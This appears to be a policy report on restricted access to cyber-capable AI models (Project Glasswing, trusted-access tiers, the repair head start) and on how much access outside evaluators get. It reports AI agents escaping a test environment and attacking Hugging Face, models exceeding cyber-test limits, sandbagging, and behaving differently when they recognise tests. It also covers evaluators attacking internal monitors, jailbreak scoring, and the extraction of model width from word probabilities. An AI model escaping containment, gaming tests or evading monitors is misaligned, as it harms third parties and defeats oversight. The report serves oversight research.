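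Thresholds are less sensitive on their own than the usual division implies. A user who learns that a filter blocks anything scoring above some number can do little with it, because the product doesn't display scores. With a working copy of the filter, the user could score any number of requests without the developer noticing. Anthropic's probe offers some protection against this because it only works with the internals of the protected model, which outsiders don't have unless the model is open-weight.

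No published test covers monitoring rules, but there is a fairly strong reason to keep them secret. If finding a serious weakness takes tens of thousands of attempts, an attacker will probably trigger the filter many times, and a developer that reviews accounts with repeated blocks may catch the attacker before they find one. An attacker who knew how many blocks led to a review could stop just short of that number.

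Developers have much less reason to hide a safeguard's existence. Fable 5's documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), disclosed that the model would limit its help with developing advanced AI models and that this would "not be visible to the user". Users knew about the safeguard but could not tell when it was affecting their answers. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust a poor result, because it might reflect the hidden limit rather than the model's ability. Anthropic reversed the decision within two days, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." It now openly switches users to a weaker model when the safeguard applies. As with DES, secrecy about one part made people suspicious of the whole product.

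Anthropic has since published long lists of what its cybersecurity filter is meant to block and allow, from ransomware to routine debugging. The lists help legitimate users and let critics argue about where the limits should be. They don't give the exact boundary, because the filter also blocks a margin of probably harmless requests.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a lower "discoverability" score to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the highest score to one that is already public. The lower score is reasonable while a repair is under way, but it can make a jailbreak look safer than it is, because nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't found it independently. IBM and the NSA kept an attack technique secret for about 16 years, but entrants in Anthropic's public challenge took only six days to find a way through, so a developer that keeps a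 weakness secret should expect to gain weeks at best.

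## Who should get a dangerous model before everyone else?

If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers have an equally good model. This is a sound reason to restrict a model for some months, but the head start helps much less when repairs are slow, as many were in 2026. Restricting access also lets the developer choose whom to protect first, and the developer can profit from that choice.

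### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*) reports that the members include Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, and that about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it did this because the same abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and defenders needed to act first.

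Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous came from an experiment with the Firefox browser. The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into *exploits* (working attacks that use a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

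Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the scheme's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 400 of them. On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

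### One model in two forms

A week later Anthropic started selling a Mythos-class model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with cybersecurity and biology filters, and vetted users got Mythos 5, with fewer of them. The US export order interrupted both within days, but Anthropic kept the arrangement after the government lifted the order. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as "the same underlying model". On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so a scientist using the public form loses little on most work.

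In April, people outside Glasswing could not use the model even for harmless tasks. Selling two forms of the model limits the restriction to dangerous tasks, but protection then depends on the filters, and anyone who gets past them has a Mythos-class model. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. Fable 5 went on sale seven days later. Anthropic seems to have given up precision. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), a manager said the filters were deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate security work.

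In August Anthropic added a way for business customers to use Mythos 5 without direct access. The model scans their code, and they receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because customers cannot tell the model to write an exploit. But a list of flaws also shows an attacker where to look, so the protection depends on customers scanning only code they own.

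### Who qualifies?

OpenAI's equivalent scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red. Anthropic reorganised its own Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. The table compares the two schemes, using Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages. Penetration testing is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised.

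| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Individuals and organisations | Individuals and organisations |
| Higher tiers | Organisations only, with up to 75 users, or 25 at the top | Organisations only, with rare exceptions; separate approval for the newest cyber model |
| Identity checks | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; business registration for organisations | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; business verification for organisations |
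| Uses in the lower tier | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Much the same |
| Uses in the higher tiers | Penetration testing and writing exploits; at the top, testing systems such as power grids | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Work for outside customers | With separate approval | Not under Daybreak; a separate partner programme |
| Logging | Anthropic keeps data by default, for 30 days with Mythos models; some customers are exempt | OpenAI keeps data unless the customer arranges otherwise |

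The lower tiers differ more than the table shows. Anthropic's lower tier includes the Mythos models, with some safeguards relaxed for defensive work. OpenAI's lower tier relaxes safeguards on some models, but the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their ordinary safeguards unless the user has Red approval. An independent researcher can therefore get less restricted access to Anthropic's best model than to OpenAI's.

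Logging matters because an identity check reveals little about what somebody will do after passing it. Both companies allow exceptions for customers who don't want their data stored, and both are building ways to monitor them. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that for the company's most capable cyber model, these customers generally need a separate safety-processing system, and all customers must by default connect from approved network addresses.

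### How long is the head start?

Let *L* be the number of months between defenders getting a model and attackers getting one as capable, and *R* the number of months needed to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. The useful window is

*W* = *L* − *R*

One estimate of *L* comes from open-weight models, since attackers can use them freely. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

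| Time until attackers catch up | Window if repair takes two months | Window if repair takes nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | −5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | −3 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | −2 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 3 months |

By AISI's figures, an organisation that needs two months finishes two to five months before attackers catch up, while one that needs nine months is exposed for two to five months. The head start still helps the slower organisation, which would have been exposed for all nine months if everyone had received the model on the same day.

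Organisations that get access late have less time for repairs. Those that joined Glasswing in June had lost two months, so if attackers were four months behind and repairs took two months, these organisations would finish just as attackers caught up.

Two months is a realistic repair time for a well-staffed organisation. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the industry convention is to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users can install it. Together that is about 59 days. The two-week average is probably too low for flaws in general, because it can only include patched ones.

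AISI's estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models may be too short for Mythos Preview. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 narrow cyber tests, and that the lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. Opus 4.6 almost never produced an exploit in the Firefox experiment, so an open-weight model that matches it is still well short of Mythos Preview.

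Tests of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, suggest the same. It came out in July, more than three months after Mythos Preview, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels of a test built on 41 Chrome browser flaws, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Its developer has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

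On other tasks the gap may be closing faster. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. For Mythos Preview, the lag is probably more than four months, but nobody can estimate *L* to the nearest month. A stolen model or a jailbreak of Fable could also end the window early.

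### How many flaws were repaired?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's May update does not include a total for all its partners, so it is unknown how many of the 10,000 flaws they fixed.

Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Specialists, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of these had been patched. For flaws of every severity, Openwall (2026) quotes 97 patched out of 1,596 disclosed.

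Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

More time did not help much. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Of 26,153 findings, about 2,550 had been reported to maintainers, and the ledger listed 202 of those (8%) as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard put the number fixed at 421 (about 17%), and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. The model also overrated severity. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the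 maintainers.

For most of these projects, nine months looks more realistic than two. Large partners that repair their own code benefit most from the head start, while volunteers receive reports faster than they can handle them. Anthropic also has more than 23,000 findings it has not reported. Some will be false alarms, but if the list leaked, attackers could find the real vulnerabilities without a Mythos-class model.

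### Unauthorised use

Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Members of a private chat group guessed the model's online address, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and an earlier data breach at another company had revealed to the group how Anthropic named its models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

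The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks such as building websites, to avoid detection, so there is no evidence that the breach caused an attack. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, concluded that China must have got in too, but his only evidence was how easily the group had done it. The breach did not involve the weights, and Anthropic could in principle cut the group off. But the group reportedly had access for two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published.

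Lindner's more useful point was that a leak becomes more likely with every organisation added. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance per month of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach in a month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and with 200 it is about 87%. Wider access gets more software repaired but makes the window more likely to close early. This is a reason to require strict security from each new member, as Anthropic says it does, and to give some users only the results.

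### Who is left out?

Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. At that stage the company explained its choice of partners only in general terms, saying that an attack on a partner's software could be catastrophic and, for most partners, could affect more than 100 million people. Applicants could not tell from this how to qualify.

The rules are now much more specific. A firm that does penetration testing can apply for Anthropic's middle tier by showing, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. For the top tier, Anthropic reviews each new applicant in depth with the US government. But existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic chose under the earlier, vaguer standard, move into that tier without reapproval for current models.

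In October Anthropic also listed reasons for turning organisations down, including the legal environment an applicant works in, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. In a later version of the page, Anthropic asks for more detailed evidence but leaves this list out.

Small firms and poorer countries also complain that the scheme began with some of the world's richest companies. The usual reply is that these companies make software everybody uses, so a repair to Firefox protects a village clinic as well as a bank. That is true if the clinic installs updates. But these repairs do not protect code that a small organisation wrote for itself, and security companies inside the scheme can still build products that those outside cannot match.

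Both developers have tried to reduce the gap. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for groups that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised access. Credits pay for model use, but the maintainers in Anthropic's figures mainly lacked people to check and repair flaws. Countries that cannot count on access may turn to open-weight models instead, which would leave their defenders with nothing better than what attackers can download. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

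### Would a cheaper model do?

Restricting Mythos gives defenders little advantage if cheap, public models can find the same flaws. The security specialist Bruce Schneier takes this view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but he describes no test of that claim. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly. Anthropic concedes that public models find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

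Some of Anthropic's own results support the critics. In a test of rediscovering known flaws, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale with safeguards, scored 81.3% with them off. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same problems, by whatever means.

The gap looks larger for exploits. Lawfare argues that open-weight models have given everyone useful attack tools, but the evaluation it cites found that an earlier Kimi model was weaker than its closed rivals at discovering and exploiting flaws. The Firefox experiment shows a much bigger difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself.

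An independent attempt to reproduce the findings would be better evidence than these comparisons. It should give a small model the same complete programs that Mythos searched, rather than point it to the faulty lines, because finding them is the hardest part of the work. It should also use flaws that nobody had published when the model was trained, and count false alarms and cost along with successes. No published result meets these conditions. If a small model did nearly as well as Mythos, the case for withholding Mythos would be much weaker, but repairing the flaws would be more urgent.

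### Security reasons and commercial ones

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He has an interest in criticizing a competitor, and OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber models. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but thought the caution was justified. He checked one claim himself and confirmed that a fix in the operating system OpenBSD was to code that was 27 years old.

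Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, but gained publicity and close relationships with some of the world's largest companies. Axios notes that selective access lets both developers earn money from dangerous abilities while they consider selling shares to the public. Whatever the motive, outsiders can examine whether the rules would stop a company from favouring its own interests.

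Published criteria are the easiest safeguard to provide. Anthropic largely provides them for its middle tier by listing the evidence it accepts. OpenAI names broader factors, including an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leave more to its judgement. It does say that a purchase cannot guarantee access, so customers can't simply buy their way in if it keeps to that.

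Appeals are weaker. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application, whereas a real appeal would go to someone with no stake in the sale. It can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees a breach of its policies.

An end date would tie the restriction to its stated purpose. AISI's estimate of the lag implies that a head start that began in April 2026 should have ended between August and November. Anthropic widened access in August and October, as you would expect if the restriction were for security. But it has also released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Each more capable model can justify a new head start, so restricted access could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A developer could avoid this by announcing, for each model, a review date and the evidence that would lead it to lift or extend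 the restriction.

An independent body could check that evidence and hear the appeals. The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, but it has its own interest in which countries and companies get access. The independent body would need to see the applications, the reasons for refusals and the record of repairs, including the figures that Garrity could not reconcile.

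## How much access do independent evaluators need?

An evaluator who can only send queries to a model may be able to show that it has a dangerous ability, but can rarely show that it lacks one. Showing that an ability is absent takes many more attempts, access to the model's internals or the developer's records, and usually several weeks. Evaluators seldom got all of this before autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work inside their companies. The terms vary widely, and the developers can still withhold evidence or decline to invite an evaluator back.

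### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. The information from the developer covers the training data, the tools and settings the model runs with, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. The paper defines three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

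| Level | Model | Information | Working days | What an evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to unfinished and helpful-only versions, with filters on or off | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; how its safeguards work; brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 | Obvious dangers, but not that a danger is absent |
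| AL2 | Grey-box: retraining on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each word; filter responses | How the developer ran its tests; detailed settings | At least 20 | A more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities; how safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
| AL3 | White-box: all internals; any kind of retraining; direct access to filters | Contents of the training data; full test reports; exact filter thresholds | More than 20 | The most accurate estimate, including hidden abilities and whether the developer's own results are right |

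At AL2, the evaluator retrains the model through the developer's interface and never holds the weights. The 20 working days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think companies could provide AL2 now.

More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. Evaluators who have read all the training data may still need white-box access to find a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A full set of internal reports is of little use to a team with only a week to read them.

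The access levels describe a single evaluation of a model, and that evaluation could go well even if the company has poor security or staff who ignore its safety rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of a whole company. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

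### What queries miss

The argument for deeper access goes back to 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an audit's result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of. Charnock and colleagues, summarising the evidence, report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

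White-box access lets evaluators rely less on guesswork. They can calculate which small change to the model's internal activity would make a dangerous answer more likely, make that change and see what the model produces. They can also briefly retrain the model to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back.

Later experiments support the argument. Two 2025 studies, by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that such methods can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary queries miss. Taylor and colleagues used a model's internal activity to look for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. But the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they would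 add to a test of Claude or GPT.

An ability that appears only after retraining is less worrying in a closed model, because ordinary customers cannot retrain it. The ability matters much more if the developer sells retraining as a service, plans to publish the weights or might have them stolen.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose that a dangerous behaviour appears in a share *p* of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that an evaluator sees no sign of it in *n* attempts is

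(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in 3% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of missing it. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Getting it below 5% takes 99 attempts. For a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to get below 5%, and a product with a million users could still produce that behaviour every day.

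Limits on time and queries affect what a clean result means. If each attempt is a software task that takes the model eight hours, and the developer allows ten at once, 200 attempts take 160 hours, or almost a week nonstop. An evaluator with one week of access would not have time to fix a faulty set-up and start again.

Deeper access can reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs to detect a rare dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour is a one-word answer that the model gives 3% of the time, an evaluator who can see the model's probability for each word can read off that 3% from a single query. This works much less well for long tasks, where the behaviour depends on many steps.

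More attempts do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If *p* is 3% in ordinary use but zero in testing, the chance of missing the behaviour is 100%, however large *n* is. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts of the developer's own tests would help evaluators tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Records of how the model behaves in real use would probably help even more.

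### What evaluators received before September 2026

The limits on evaluators' access were clear from the first major test. METR's forerunner examined GPT-4 for OpenAI, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its view that evaluators would need to test the final version and retrain the model to judge it reliably. Two and a half years later, Apollo and AISI had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

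Evaluators began to get more information. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic also gave British and American government testers several versions of their filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Other disclosures were more limited. For one report on an OpenAI model, METR received only the company's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict internal results.

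In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires or had given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. Brundage and colleagues wrote the same month that most outside assessments relied on public information and products.

Narrow access inside a company can still yield useful findings. In March, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic was already relying on to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, did the same to the systems OpenAI was already relying on, with a similar result.

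An investigation of a real incident was more rushed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers initially had two days at OpenAI to find out why, but ended up with six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered these agents significantly less reliable than human researchers.

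### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer and can publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". But on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

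Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

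A report METR published in November shows what deep access can add. METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this acceleration was not clear from public models alone but became visible once METR included unreleased ones. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow further progress, so readers cannot fully check those conclusions.

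OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws mainly on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
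| Apollo Research | Selected models, some unreleased or unfinished; relevant training data and test results; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Unfinished versions, records of behaviour and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | No specific terms reported |
| Transluce | Selected models, some unreleased; OpenAI's alignment tests and their results; safety documents; approved staff | Findings, except those about models used only inside OpenAI |
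| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work proceeds, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

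The announced terms do not specify who pays. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although developers give it free access and usage credits. Coverage of the agreements mentions no fees for the other three. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's general policy, outside assessors receive money or subsidised computing, and payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. Goodfire's position is the most awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi compares its assessment to contract work.

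Critics thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

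The rules on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff seem the most restrictive. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports, but the rules also mean that nobody can report a problem to Apollo without the company's knowledge. Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI had recently dismissed several researchers over confidential information passed to METR, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*.

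None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. An evaluator at AL3 could understand a model thoroughly and still not know whether the company does.

### The developers' objections

Developers worry most about leaks. An evaluator who has tested a filter knows its weaknesses, and one given a helpful-only model could misuse it. Even the probabilities a model gives to each word can reveal details of its size and design. The usual remedies are legal agreements, temporary accounts, structured access and logs of what each person opened.

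Evaluators need good security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes physical login keys, approved devices and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Attackers still stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Tests can also go wrong. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. The company sometimes lowers safeguards for such tests. That risk is a good reason to require evaluators to be competent, but not to exclude them, since OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test the month before.

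A legal agreement offers less protection for know-how. People who have worked at one developer can carry ideas to the next without copying a file, and evaluators often work with several. Reuters reports that two remedies are under discussion. Company staff could watch embedded teams as they work, and people embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. Observers would protect secrets, but they would also learn what evaluators were looking for and might discourage employees from speaking freely.

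The ban on working at two companies would be reasonable for individuals but a mistake for organisations, because there are so few of them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money.

Evaluations also take up staff time, particularly when each one begins with a negotiation over terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards and a single employee to coordinate the work, as companies in other industries do.

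Giving evaluators twenty working days before every release would significantly delay companies that release several models a year, and the model may change so much in that time that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Evaluators can avoid much of this by assessing a company at regular intervals instead of before each launch, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*. These assessments also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases. They can go out of date quickly, though, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

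### Can an evaluator afford to be critical?

An evaluator whose access depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. METR was unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies had no right to approve the final text, but METR let them remove non-public details and set itself a fairly high bar for contesting those removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. METR said it made some of these choices because it needed good working relationships.

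Companies could also leave the project without anyone announcing it. This seems more serious than the softened wording, because readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing how its assessment was going. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure rules in future.

Companies can influence a report in other ways. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

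Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer without ending their relationship. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated AI research, and criticised the staff survey behind them. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. But METR is hard to replace and had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, so a smaller group might reasonably feel less secure.

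Anthropic's rules for newer evaluators could make this worse. Evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. This gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable just when the public knows least about how it works with the company. Agreeing on a fixed term of access before anyone knows the findings would remove some of that pressure.

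Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They suggest standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees American accountants.

### Minimum conditions and legal protection

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR staff contributed to the standard. Under AEF-1, evaluators should have the technical access they need to test for the particular characteristics they are assessing. Where relevant, this includes the model's standing instructions, facts about its training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. Evaluators should also be able to retrain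 the model if its users can.

Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify which access methods are necessary in which cases. How much access is enough depends on what the evaluator is testing, so a developer could also meet the standard by narrowing the question. METR's access at OpenAI may be enough to support a claim about one training run, but it would not support a claim that OpenAI's models are safe. Readers therefore need to know what access an evaluator requested but did not get. In October, METR proposed that developers allow public disclosure of this information, private interviews with staff, and timely publication.

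Researchers who have no agreement with a developer often have to break a public model's terms of use to test its safeguards, and can lose their accounts or face legal claims as a result. Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, which are promises or laws that protect people who do such work in good faith. These would cover only auditors who follow established good practice, and would not excuse negligence. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have broad access and protection from reprisals by AI companies.

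A safe harbour would make it easier to study products already on sale and to publish bad news about them. It would help embedded evaluators much less, because a developer can end that relationship without suing, by not renewing the agreement.

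## How can access be given without giving away secrets?

Developers and evaluators can already share a good deal without revealing their secrets, but the usual methods depend on trusting people. Most outside access to leading models in 2026 relied on contracts, company laptops and supervised accounts. In August, a pilot on a Google model used hardware that hid the test from the developer and the model from the tester, but the model was small and the testers still had to partly trust Google. Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer, but they take dozens of times as long as running the model and do not hide the test questions from the developer.

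### Research interfaces

In a research interface, as Shevlane proposed it, an outsider sends the developer a program to run on the model and gets back only the result. The program might record the activity in one layer as the model processes a certain prompt.

Word probabilities can reveal a model's width, which is one measure of its size. Charnock and colleagues cite a method for finding it from 2024 research by Carlini and others. A language model's last step is to multiply an internal list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width, by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of *V* possible words. Because *V* is much larger than *h*, the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, however many prompts a user tries. A user can therefore find *h* by collecting more than *h* lists and counting how many are independent. Returning only a few rounded probabilities makes this harder, but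 also makes the interface less useful for research.

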